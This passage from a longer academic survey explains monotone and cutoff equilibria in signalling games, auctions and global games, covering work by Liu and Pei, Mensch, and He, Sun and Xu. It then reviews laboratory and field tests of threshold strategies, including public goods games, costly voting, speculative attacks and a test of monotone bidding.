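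The general proof follows the same steps. Suppose a lower type chooses a costlier signal than a higher type does. The lower type would choose the costlier signal only if that signal made the better reply more likely. Switching to it costs the higher type less than the lower type and benefits the higher type at least as much. Since the lower type is willing to choose the costlier signal, the higher type would strictly gain by switching to it, which contradicts the higher type's choice of the less costly one.

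The proof does not use the receiver's payoffs, so the result also holds if the receiver has private information or if there are many different receivers. The receiver need not behave sensibly either, because every best reply by the sender to any receiver strategy is monotone. This is single crossing against every strategy, the stronger of the two properties in the first section.

The theorem does not guarantee a unique equilibrium. Suppose that a quarter of the workers are talented, and that the employer gains 1 by giving the good job to a talented graduate, loses 1 by giving it to any other graduate, and always loses by giving it to a non-graduate. In one equilibrium, nobody gets a degree and everybody gets the bad job. In another, all the talented workers and a third of the others get degrees, so half of the graduates are talented and the employer is indifferent about which job to give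 them. He gives graduates the good job with probability 3/4, which is worth 1.5 to the less talented workers, exactly the cost of their degree.

### A gamble that only the low type takes

With two possible replies, a single probability describes any lottery over them, so all types who prefer the same reply rank lotteries the same way. With three replies, types who agree on the order of the replies can rank lotteries differently, because one lottery can give a higher chance of both the best and the worst reply. For example, two people who agree on the order of three jobs can disagree about whether a coin toss between the top and bottom jobs is better than the middle job for certain.

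Liu and Pei use this to construct a non-monotone equilibrium. With particular numbers, the payoffs to a worker who takes a costly or a cheap course are:

| | Bottom job | Middle job | Top job | Toss between bottom and top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High type, costly course | −0.3 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| High type, cheap course | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Low type, costly course | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.05 |
| Low type, cheap course | 0.8 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.35 |

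These payoffs are monotone-supermodular. Both types prefer better jobs and the cheap course. Whatever the job, taking the costly course instead of the cheap one lowers the high type's payoff by 0.1 less than the low type's, and the high type gains more from each step up to a better job.

Suppose the employer gives the middle job after the cheap course and tosses a coin between the top and bottom jobs after the costly one. The high type expects a payoff of 1 from the cheap course and 0.8 from the costly one, and so takes the cheap course. The low type expects 1 and 1.05, and so takes the costly course. After the costly course, the toss is worth 0.35 more to the low type than the middle job would be, because she does not mind the bottom job much. The high type values the two equally.

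In the example, the employer's strategy is optimal because a high type who took the cheap course is most useful in the middle job, and a low type who took the costly course is equally useful in all three. Liu and Pei note that a non-monotone equilibrium still exists even if the employer has strict preferences about the low type's job. In that equilibrium, the low type always takes the costly course and the high type sometimes takes the cheap one.

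### Restoring the ranking

The employer in this example mixes the top and bottom jobs while skipping the middle one. Some assumptions about the receiver's payoff rule this out. Suppose the jobs are numbered 1 to 3 and the employer's loss is the squared distance between a worker's job and the job that suits her best. If the worker is equally likely to suit job 1 or job 3, the average losses from jobs 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 1 and 2, so the employer chooses job 2. When payoffs are strictly concave in the job, the employer can be indifferent only between two neighbouring jobs. Any two lotteries of this kind can be ranked, so the proof for two replies still works.

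Liu and Pei's second theorem requires less than strict concavity. Under every belief about the sender's type, the receiver's payoff must have a single peak, or two equal peaks next to each other. Checking each type separately is not enough, because averaging over types can destroy this property, just as it can destroy single crossing. If the three jobs pay the employer 10, 1 and 0 with one type and 0, 1 and 10 with another, an employer who thinks the types equally likely expects 5, 1 and 5.

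Their third theorem allows any payoff for the receiver and restricts the sender further. Her payoff must have the form

$$f(a_1,a_2)\,v(\theta,a_1) + c(\theta,a_1),$$

where $\theta$ is her type, $a_1$ her action and $a_2$ the reply, and $v$ is never negative and never falls as the type rises. Types may differ in how much they care about the reply, but for a given signal they all measure replies on the same scale $f$. A lottery over any number of replies then reduces to its average on that scale, and one number again ranks all lotteries. The workers in the example violate this condition because only the low type prefers the toss to the middle job.

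*Single-Crossing Differences in Convex Environments* (Kartik, Lee and Rappoport, 2022) characterises the payoffs that satisfy a related property, under which the difference in expected payoff between any two lotteries changes sign at most once as the type rises, either upwards or downwards. The types that choose a given option therefore form an interval, but the property does not determine which end of the range chooses which option. The coder and the manager satisfy it in both of their equilibria.

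Liu and Pei apply their results to warranties. Spence argued in 1977 that a long warranty signals a reliable product, but several empirical studies in the 1980s found that the opposite was often true. Liu and Pei point out that a firm's return from a sale may depend on quality, for example through word of mouth, and that this makes possible an equilibrium in which the less reliable product has the longer warranty. If the firm's payoff is monotone-supermodular, their theorems rule out such an equilibrium when consumers buy at most one unit, or when each further unit is worth less to them. The payoff is not monotone-supermodular if a low-quality firm would lose money on each sale under a high-quality firm's warranty.

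These theorems all assume the Spence–Mirrlees condition. *Signaling Under Double-Crossing Preferences* (Chen, Ishida and Suen, 2022) studies senders for whom it fails because the indifference curves of two types cross twice. In equilibrium, each type below some threshold reveals itself by its action, while the types above the threshold form pairs, and both types in a pair take the same action. The strategy is not monotone, because types between the two members of a pair take other actions.

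### Beliefs after an unexpected action

The theorems of Athey and Reny cover games in which all players move at once, so they do not show that a signalling game has a monotone equilibrium. Mensch (2016), in *On the Existence of Monotone Pure-Strategy Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, extended the theorems to games with several periods in which players see each other's past actions.

The main difficulty is that a small change in strategy can cause a large change in beliefs in later periods. Suppose types are uniform between 0 and 1, and compare a strategy in which only types above 0.999 take a high action with one in which only types below 0.001 do. The strategies differ for 0.2% of types, which would hardly matter in a simultaneous game. But an observer who sees the high action infers a type near 1 in the first case and near 0 in the second.

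Monotone strategies make beliefs easier to control, because the types that take a given action always form an interval. Mensch uses this to turn the game into a static one to which Reny's theorem applies. In his construction, players who see an action that nobody was supposed to take are certain that it came from the highest type that would have taken a lower action. For example, if types below 0.4 choose action 0 and the rest choose action 2, a player who sees action 1 believes that the type is 0.4.

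A monotone equilibrium then exists if the best replies to monotone strategies are monotone. For two-period games, Mensch gives payoff conditions that guarantee this, and many signalling games satisfy them. With three or more periods, supermodular payoffs and independent types are no longer enough, because a player's first action affects what the others do in the second period, and therefore what everybody learns about them before the third. A higher type may choose a lower first action because it leads the others to more favourable beliefs. Mensch's conditions for longer games are much stricter, but they still cover stopping games such as wars of attrition.

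In the version published in 2020, Mensch determines beliefs by a different method, which is to perturb the players' strategies slightly.

### Equilibria that rely on nobody slipping

In 1975 Reinhard Selten proposed testing equilibria against small mistakes. *Monotone Perfection* (He, Sun and Xu, 2025; revised July 2026) applies this test to monotone equilibria in games with simultaneous moves.

Their first example is a first-price auction in which two bidders may bid any whole number from 0 to 8. Bidder 1's value is uniform between 0 and 5, and bidder 2's is uniform between 7 and 8. In one equilibrium, bidder 1 always bids 5 and bidder 2 always bids 6. These strategies are monotone because they are constant. Bidder 1 never wins and so loses nothing by bidding 5. But if there is any chance that bidder 2 bids less than 5 by mistake, a bid of 5 might win the prize for more than it is worth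 to bidder 1, who would do better to bid 0.

An action is weakly dominated for a type if some other action, or some lottery over actions, is at least as good whatever the other players do and better against some of their strategies. An equilibrium is admissible if almost no type takes a weakly dominated action. An equilibrium is perfect if, for at least one pattern of small mistakes in which every type takes every action with positive probability, almost every type's equilibrium action is still a best reply as the mistakes shrink to zero. In games with finitely many actions, every perfect equilibrium is admissible.

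The auction has a perfect monotone equilibrium in which bidder 2 always bids 3. Bidder 1 bids 0 if its value is below 1.5, 1 if its value is between 1.5 and 3, and 3 if its value is higher. The cutoff at 1.5 depends entirely on bidder 2's mistakes. Suppose bidder 2 makes each mistaken bid with the same small probability $\delta$. If bidder 1 has value $v$ and bids 1, it wins against a bid of 0 and ties with a bid of 1, so its expected payoff is $1.5\,\delta\,(v-1)$. If it bids 0, it ties with a bid of 0, so its expected payoff is $0.5\,\delta v$. These payoffs are equal at $v = 1.5$.

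In games with complements, the greatest equilibrium is not always robust to small mistakes. Suppose each of two players gets 0 from action 0, and action 1 gives 0 if the other player also takes it and −1 if not. Van Zandt and Vives's method, started from the highest actions, stops immediately with both players taking action 1. But if either player might take action 0 by mistake, the other should take action 0.

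### A cutoff equilibrium that fails the test

He, Sun and Xu then show that a game can satisfy Athey's single crossing condition and have no perfect monotone equilibrium at all. Their example has two players with independent types $t_1$ and $t_2$, uniform between 0 and 1, and each player chooses action 1 or action 2. Player 1's gain from taking action 2 instead of action 1 is

$$-\tfrac{5}{24} + \tfrac{t_1}{6} - \tfrac{t_2}{6} \;\text{ if player 2 takes action 1,} \qquad \tfrac{3}{2} - \tfrac{7t_1}{6} + \tfrac{t_2}{2} \;\text{ if player 2 takes action 2.}$$

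The first expression is always negative and the second is always positive, so every type of player 1 wants to match player 2. Every type of player 2 wants to differ from player 1, because by taking action 2 instead of action 1 it gains 2 if player 1 takes action 1 and loses 8 if player 1 takes action 2.

If player 2 takes action 1 below a cutoff $x_2$ and action 2 above it, player 1's expected gain from action 2 is

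$$D_1(t_1) = \left(\tfrac{7}{4} - 2x_2\right)\left(1 + \tfrac{x_2}{6} - \tfrac{2t_1}{3}\right).$$

The second factor is always positive, so the gain has the same sign for every type of player 1, and single crossing holds. All types prefer action 2 if $x_2$ is below 7/8 and action 1 if it is above, and all are indifferent if $x_2 = 7/8$. Player 2 is indifferent only if player 1 takes action 1 with probability 4/5. The only monotone equilibrium therefore has a cutoff of 4/5 for player 1 and 7/8 for player 2.

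Now suppose that player 2 sometimes slips, and that a slip leads to action 1 five times out of six and to action 2 once, whatever player 2's type. Player 1's gains from action 2 are:

| | $t_1 = 0$ | $t_1 = 0.5$ | $t_1 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 follows the equilibrium strategy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 2 slips to action 1 | −0.292 | −0.208 | −0.125 |
| Player 2 slips to action 2 | 1.750 | 1.167 | 0.583 |
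| Average over the two kinds of slip | 0.049 | 0.021 | −0.007 |

The equilibrium strategy leaves every type of player 1 indifferent, so even very rare slips determine player 1's best action. Neither kind of slip violates single crossing by itself, but averaged over both kinds, the gain from taking action 2 instead of action 1 falls from positive to negative as player 1's type rises, crossing zero at 7/8. Player 1's best reply is therefore to take action 2 with a type below 7/8 and action 1 with a type above it, the opposite of the equilibrium strategy.

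The equilibrium also fails under other patterns of slips, even if their probability depends on player 2's type. He, Sun and Xu prove that player 1's best reply is then either the same action for every type, or action 2 for low types and action 1 for high types. But the equilibrium requires action 1 from types below 4/5 and action 2 from types above it.

The game does have a perfect equilibrium, which also uses cutoffs but in the opposite direction. Player 1 takes action 2 when $t_1$ is below 1/5, and player 2 takes action 2 when $t_2$ is below about 0.172. Almost every type of player 1 strictly prefers its action in this equilibrium, so mistakes that are rare enough do not change that action.

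### Why increasing differences survive mistakes

Increasing differences fail in this game because player 1's gain from action 2 falls with the type when player 2 takes action 2. He, Sun and Xu prove that a perfect monotone equilibrium exists if each player's expected payoff has increasing differences in the player's own action and type whenever the other players use monotone strategies.

The proof uses slips whose probabilities do not depend on a player's type. A player who might slip in effect draws at random between an intended monotone strategy and several constant strategies, each taking the same action at every type. Constant strategies are also monotone, so increasing differences hold against each strategy in the draw, and averaging over the draw preserves them. The game with slips therefore satisfies the conditions of the earlier existence theorems and has a monotone equilibrium. As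 the slips become rarer, a subsequence of these equilibria converges to a monotone equilibrium of the original game, and this limit is perfect by construction.

When actions have several parts, increasing differences are not sufficient. In another of He, Sun and Xu's examples, each player's actions are pairs of zeros and ones, and player 1's payoffs, measured relative to the action (0, 0), are:

| Player 1's action | Player 2 takes (0, 0) | Player 2 takes (0, 1) | Player 2 takes (1, 0) |
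|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −7 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | −1 | 7 | −1/2 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If player 2 takes (1, 1), all four actions give player 1 the same payoff. Payoffs do not depend on types, so increasing differences hold trivially, and expected payoffs are quasi-supermodular when the other player's strategy is monotone. In one monotone equilibrium, player 1 takes (0, 0) when its type is below 4/5 and (1, 1) when it is above. But a coin toss between (0, 1) and (1, 0) is as good as (0, 0) or (1, 1) in most cases, and better by 1/4 if player 2 takes (1, 0), which player 2 would do only by mistake.

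An admissible strategy for player 1 can therefore use only (0, 1) and (1, 0). The order on actions does not rank these two, so a monotone strategy must take the same one at every type. If player 1 always takes (0, 1), player 2's best reply is (0, 1), but player 1's best reply to that is (1, 0). If player 1 always takes (1, 0), player 2's best reply is (0, 0), but player 1's best reply to that is (0, 1). Neither strategy can be part of an equilibrium, so no monotone equilibrium is admissible, and none is perfect.

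The remedy is to require payoffs to be supermodular, not just quasi-supermodular, in a player's own action. The payoffs from (0, 0) and (1, 1) then add up to at least as much as those from (0, 1) and (1, 0), so a coin toss between (0, 1) and (1, 0) cannot weakly dominate both (0, 0) and (1, 1). If payoffs also have increasing differences, a perfect monotone equilibrium exists. This result covers McAdams's uniform-price auction and, under Reny's special order on types, the version with risk-averse bidders. He, Sun and Xu give a separate proof for first-price auctions, all-pay auctions and price competition, where payoffs jump when one player narrowly outbids or undercuts another.

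## Laboratory and field tests of cutoff play, 1991 to 2026

In He, Sun and Xu's theory, players' mistakes are vanishingly rare, but people in experiments make them in several percent of their decisions, so tests for cutoffs have to allow for errors. Laboratory experimenters assign the types and can count the errors directly, while economists studying markets have to infer the types from the actions because nobody records them.

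### Counting errors in contribution games

A subject who receives a new private cost in each of six rounds might pay at costs of 2, 5 and 9 but not at 7, 12 and 15. No cutoff fits all six choices, but a cutoff of 6 misclassifies only the payment at 9, and a cutoff of 10 misclassifies only the refusal at 7. Experimenters usually estimate a subject's cutoff as the one that misclassifies the fewest choices, and use the share misclassified to measure how far the subject departs from a threshold strategy. *Testing game-theoretic models of free riding* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1991) was an early source for methods of this kind.

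A second paper by Palfrey and Rosenthal, *Testing for Effects of Cheap Talk in a Public Goods Game* (1991), gave each of three players a private endowment and paid all three a benefit if at least two of them contributed. In equilibrium, a player contributes if the endowment is worth less than the benefit times the probability that exactly one of the others contributes. The data strongly supported this prediction when players chose simultaneously without messages. When players could first send each other a message, they responded heavily to the messages they received, but the messages they sent showed less of a pattern.

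*Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments* (Palfrey and Prisbrey, working paper 1993, published 1997) used a game with a simpler prediction. Each member of a group of four held a token and learned privately what it was worth to keep, a whole number drawn at random from 1 to 20. Spending the token paid a fixed amount $V$ to everyone in the group. A selfish player should therefore spend the token if its value is below $V$ and keep it if above, whatever the others do. The 64 subjects each played four sequences of ten rounds, with $V$ equal to 3, 6, 10 or 15.

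In 178 of the 256 sequences, or 70%, some cutoff fitted every choice. Coin tosses at ten different token values would fit a cutoff in only 11 of the 1,024 possible patterns. In 56% of the sequences, the estimated cutoff was exactly $V$. That figure is probably a little too high, because Palfrey and Prisbrey chose the cutoff nearest to $V$ when several fitted equally well. Such ties are common, since ten draws between 1 and 20 leave gaps of about two between neighbouring values.

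The estimate also depends on the method. The single cutoff that misclassifies the fewest choices across all subjects is $1.1V$. A smooth response curve fitted to the same choices puts the cutoff at $1.64V$ for inexperienced subjects and $1.40V$ for experienced ones. Most errors came from spending too readily. Subjects failed to spend a token worth less than $V$ only 4% of the time, but spent tokens worth more than $V$ more often. Errors of this second kind raise the cutoff from the fitted curve but have little effect on the one that misclassifies the fewest choices.

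In half the sessions each subject had nine tokens instead of one, and so had ten actions. Because each token spent changes the payoff by the same amount, a selfish player should still spend all nine or none. The predicted strategy is monotone but never uses the eight actions in between. Subjects sometimes spent only some of their tokens, mostly when they were inexperienced and almost always when the tokens were worth more than $V$. In earlier experiments by Isaac and Walker, where everybody had the same fixed token value, subjects split their tokens more than half the time.

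Giving every subject the same fixed value seems to matter a great deal. Subjects followed the selfish cutoff without error in 118 of Palfrey and Prisbrey's 256 sequences, but in only 7 of 76 in Isaac and Walker's data. Palfrey and Prisbrey also got high contributions in an extra session with one fixed value for everybody, so their laboratory procedure does not explain the difference, and they could not identify what does.

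### Costly voting

Voters in an election, unlike players in the token game, need to predict what others will do. *The Paradox of Voter Participation* (Levine and Palfrey 2007) tested the costly voting model of the 1980s in the laboratory. As the model predicts, turnout fell as the electorate grew, rose when the two sides were more equal in size, and was higher among supporters of the less popular candidate. The model was less accurate about the level of turnout, as fewer people voted than predicted in small electorates and more did in large ones.

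Levine and Palfrey inferred cutoffs from decisions to vote, whereas Kuo and Wang (2013), in *The Use of Strategy Methods in Experimental Pivotal-Voting Game*, had subjects state them. Their 108 students played in electorates of nine, split into sides of 3 and 6 or 4 and 5. Members of the winning side received 105 units and the others 5, and voting costs were drawn uniformly between 0 and 55. Before learning their cost, each student entered the highest cost at which they would vote, and a computer then voted or abstained for them.

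As in the earlier voting example, the best cutoff is half the gain from winning (here 50) times the probability that the vote matters. The third column of the table shows the cutoffs this rule gives for the turnout that Kuo and Wang observed, assuming the votes are independent.

| Group | Equilibrium cutoff | Best reply to actual turnout | Average cutoff chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 voters against 6 | 22.7 | 22.0 | 27.9 |
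| 6 voters against 3 | 20.6 | 21.3 | 23.0 |
| 4 voters against 5 | 25.3 | 25.6 | 32.1 |
| 5 voters against 4 | 24.9 | 26.0 | 28.4 |

All four groups chose cutoffs that were too high. Other voters' high cutoffs explain little of this, because the best reply to actual turnout is close to the equilibrium. The four cutoffs were in the order the model predicts. Individual subjects also moved their own cutoffs in the predicted direction in 57% to 68% of cases, about as often as in Levine and Palfrey's data.

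This design shows how students' cutoffs change from round to round, but not whether they would use a cutoff if left to themselves, because it forces them to. Students responded strongly to whether recent votes had been close enough for one vote to matter. They also changed their cutoffs after wins and ties, but only when they had been in the minority.

### Noise or taste

A rival account drops the sharp cutoff. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often, but not always, and they know that the others do the same. In the common logit version, a player whose payoff difference is $D$ acts with probability

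$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-D/\mu}},$$

where $\mu$ measures the noise. The probability is 1/2 for the type that would be at the cutoff, and it changes most quickly there. Mistakes are therefore most common among types for whom they cost little.

Noise raises turnout when few citizens have costs below the cutoff and many have costs above it, because mistaken votes then outnumber mistaken abstentions. In the election from the section on private costs, with costs uniform between 0 and 1 and $\mu = 0.05$, a citizen whose cost exceeds the benefit of voting by 0.05 still votes 27% of the time. This noise raises turnout from 5.4% to 6.5% among 1,000 citizens and from 0.54% to 3.6% among a million, and turnout never falls below about 3.5% however large the electorate. When the cutoff lies in the upper half of the range of costs, noise lowers turnout. Levine and Palfrey found that the logit version fits their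 data well, including the shortfall in small electorates and the excess in large ones.

*An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Models of Political Participation* (Goeree and Holt, 2005) uses the same idea to explain odd results from experiments on voting, candidate entry, volunteering and contributions towards a threshold.

Noise accounts for only part of Kuo and Wang's results. In the 4-to-5 election, it can raise the minority's turnout from the predicted 46% towards 50%, but 59% of the minority voted. To fit such turnout, Kuo and Wang add an extra reward for winning as the underdog. They estimate it at 16.7 units, compared with a difference of 100 units between winning and losing.

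A player who makes random errors can be hard to distinguish from one who never errs but has private tastes. The logit formula also describes the second player, who receives a random private bonus for acting, as in Harsanyi's games with random payoffs, and uses an exact cutoff for the cost minus the bonus. An experimenter who observes only the cost sees the frequency of acting decline gradually as the cost rises.

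Repeated choices by the same person help separate lasting tastes from noise, because a lasting taste moves the person's cutoff while noise makes the person's choices inconsistent. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1996) used this approach in *Altruism, reputation and noise in linear public goods experiments*. Forty-eight students in Barcelona played the token game with nine tokens and with $V$ equal to 6 or 10, which gave 192 estimated cutoffs. About 30% were exactly at $V$ and two thirds were within 3 of it, with the rest divided evenly between generous and spiteful cutoffs. A little over 20% of the sequences fitted a cutoff perfectly, but 60% had error rates below 10%, and errors became rarer with experience.

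This suggests a different reading of older experiments in which subjects seemed generous. If every token is worth more than $V$, the only possible mistake is to contribute one, so mistakes look like generosity. When Palfrey and Prisbrey considered only the choices in which keeping was best, their subjects appeared as generous as those in the older work. Half of their groups stayed together for ten rounds and half changed every round. The typical cutoff was the same in both, which counts against the idea that people contribute to build a reputation, though choices were noisier in the changing groups.

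### A speculative attack with 15 players

The theory of global games also predicts where the cutoff lies. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels tested this prediction with 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. They described the experiment in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001) and published the results in 2004 as *The Theory of Global Games on Test*.

Students played in groups of 15. Action A paid a safe amount $T$, either 20 or 50. Action B paid $Y$, a state drawn uniformly between 10 and 90, if at least $15(80-Y)/Z$ players chose it, where $Z$ was 60 or 100, and nothing otherwise. A higher state raised B's payoff and lowered the number of players needed to get it. In 13 sessions everyone saw $Y$, and in 12 each player saw a private signal within 10 of it. Students faced ten situations per round, in no particular order, for eight rounds at each value of $T$.

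A student's choices in a round fitted a threshold if every state or signal at which they chose A was below every one at which they chose B. Heinemann and colleagues also required that the student never take an action that was certain to be worse. Among students new to the game, 92% of strategies met both conditions. About 11 students in 15 met them in the first round, and at least 13 in 15 did in the last four rounds of every session. The share was about the same whether students saw the state or only a signal. In theory, players need not use thresholds when the state is public, since they could coordinate on B at some states and on A at higher ones. But a threshold is the best strategy for a player with almost any doubt about what the others will do.

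When $T = 20$ and $Z = 60$, the global-game cutoff is a state of 44. At 44, B needs nine players, so a player who chooses B needs at least eight of the other 14 to do the same. If the player thinks every number of others choosing B, from 0 to 14, is equally likely, the probability of this is 7/15, and B is worth $44 \times 7/15 = 20.5$, which is more than $T$. Just below 44, B needs ten players, so the probability falls to 6/15 and B is worth less than 18. With signals that can be off by 10, the exact equilibrium is slightly different.

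| $T$ | $Z$ | Private signals: predicted | Private signals: observed | Public state: global-game cutoff | Public state: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 32.4 | 29.8 | 33.3 | 26.3 |
| 20 | 60 | 41.8 | 42.0 | 44.0 | 37.8 |
| 50 | 100 | 61.0 | 55.2 | 60.0 | 53.0 |
| 50 | 60 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 64.0 | 52.6 |

Students responded to changes in $T$, and mostly to changes in $Z$, as the theory predicts. With private signals and a safe payoff of 20, their cutoffs were close to the predicted values. In the other conditions their cutoffs were lower than predicted, lying between the global-game solution and the cutoff that is best for the group, which is to choose B whenever $Y$ exceeds $T$. In the sessions with a public state, the cutoffs look like those of players who think each of the others will choose B with probability 2/3. Heinemann and colleagues warn that they picked this number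 after seeing the data.

The experiment also found little evidence that public information makes attacks unpredictable. In 24 of 26 treatments with a public state, a single state separated successful from failed attacks across all eight rounds, compared with 9 of 24 treatments with private signals. Cutoffs varied about as much between groups with a public state as between groups with private signals. Public information lowered the critical state by about 2.5, which made attacks somewhat more likely.

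The order of the stages also affected cutoffs, though it has no role in the theory. Groups that began with a safe payoff of 50 later had a cutoff at $T = 20$ about 5 lower than groups that began at $T = 20$. The students may have learned in the easier first stage that their group could coordinate.

### Reading a game as a single person's choice

Laboratory experimenters can observe cutoff play directly because they know every signal. An economist with records of which of two shops opened in each of many towns does not know the shops' private costs. In a threshold equilibrium, shop 1 opens when its cost is below a cutoff, so if it opens in 30% of towns of a certain kind, its cutoff there is the 30th percentile of its cost distribution. Economists use the same reasoning for a single consumer who buys when the benefit exceeds a private cost, except that the shop's cutoff also depends on what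 it expects its rival to do.

At the cutoff the shop is indifferent, which gives

$$(1-b)\,\pi_0 + b\,\pi_1 = c^*,$$

where $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are its earnings without and with a rival, $c^*$ is the cost at the cutoff and $b$ is the probability that a shop with this cost assigns to the rival's opening. To separate $\pi_0$ from $\pi_1$, the economist needs something that affects only the rival's profits, such as the distance to the rival's warehouse. This changes $b$ and $c^*$ but leaves the shop's own earnings the same.

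If costs are independent, $b$ is the share of towns in which the rival opens. If they are correlated, $b$ varies with the shop's own cost and is harder to find. Liu, Vuong and Xu (2016) show in *Rationalization and Identification of Binary Games with Correlated Types* that one can still recover $b$ if a town's observed features are unrelated to the private costs.

For example, suppose that in one kind of town shop 1 opens 30% of the time, shop 2 opens 50% of the time, and both open 23.7% of the time. In another kind of town the figures are 32%, 50% and 25%. The extra 2 percentage points for shop 1 come from cases where its cost is right at the cutoff. The share of towns with both shops rises by 1.3 points, so a shop at the cutoff expects its rival to open with probability $1.3/2 = 0.65$. Assuming the shops' decisions are independent would give 0.50. Averaging over all cases where shop 1 opens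 in the first kind of town would give 0.79, because that average includes shops with much lower costs.

Any assumption about types also restricts the possible data. If costs are independent and the towns are alike, both shops should open in $0.3 \times 0.5 = 15\%$ of towns, not 23.7%. If costs are correlated, the share of towns where both open can take any feasible value, but it must be the same in any two kinds of town with the same pair of opening rates, and it cannot fall when both rates rise. Liu, Vuong and Xu find that threshold equilibria can explain almost any pattern of choices if a town's features can also be related to private costs.

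It is therefore hard to tell from two-action field data alone whether firms use cutoffs. If only shops with middling costs opened, an economist who never saw the costs could describe the same shops as those with the lowest "type". Correlated choices also don't imply correlated types. Suppose each town has two shops with independent types, and each shop opens 20% of the time in half the towns and 80% of the time in the other half because the towns are in different equilibria. Then each shop opens in 50% of towns, and both open in 34%, instead of the 25% expected if their choices were independent.

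### Testing monotone bidding

Actions that vary continuously carry more information. In a procurement auction, $N$ firms bid for a contract and the lowest bid wins. If rivals' bids are independent with distribution $G$ and density $g$, a firm with cost $c$ that bids $b$ earns $(b-c)(1-G(b))^{N-1}$ on average. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cost that would make the bid optimal:

$$c = b - \frac{1-G(b)}{(N-1)\,g(b)}.$$

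Economists have long used such formulas to infer costs from bids, assuming that firms with higher costs bid more. Hsu, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a test of this assumption in *Testing for Monotone Equilibrium Strategies in Games of Incomplete Information*. They prove that independent bids from a common distribution are consistent with a strictly monotone equilibrium exactly when the inferred cost rises with the bid.

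Suppose there are three firms, 80% of bids are spread evenly between 100 and 110, and the other 20% are spread evenly between 110 and 130. For a bid just below 110, the formula gives a cost of $110 - 0.2/(2 \times 0.08) = 108.75$. For a bid just above 110, it gives $110 - 0.2/(2 \times 0.01) = 100$. Rival bids are scarce above 110, so a firm bidding just above 110 could raise its bid with little risk of losing the contract. It would bid so low only if its profit margin were already large, so its cost would have to be lower than that of firms bidding just below 110. No monotone equilibrium produces such bids. Cartel members who have agreed to lose may well submit them, because their bids need not reflect their costs.

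Implied costs depend on the density of bids, which is hard to estimate. Hsu and colleagues avoid the problem by turning the condition into a long list of inequalities between averages that they can compute directly from the data. They combine the violations into one statistic and use resampled data to judge whether it is too large to be due to chance. A 2021 test by Liu and Vuong covered only first-price auctions. Hsu and colleagues' test also covers contests, public good provision and firms that choose output, and it can adjust for differences between auctions.

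They apply it to asphalt paving contracts that Aaltio and co-authors had already examined for collusion. The test finds evidence against monotone bidding in the data where the earlier work found a cartel, and does not reject it where the earlier work found none. The agreement is encouraging, but collusion is not the only possible cause of a rejection. The method assumes that firms are risk-neutral and draw independent costs from the same distribution, and the implied costs could also fall as bids rise if any of these assumptions fails. The method does not carry over to two-action games, because the choices have no density from which to work out each player's type.
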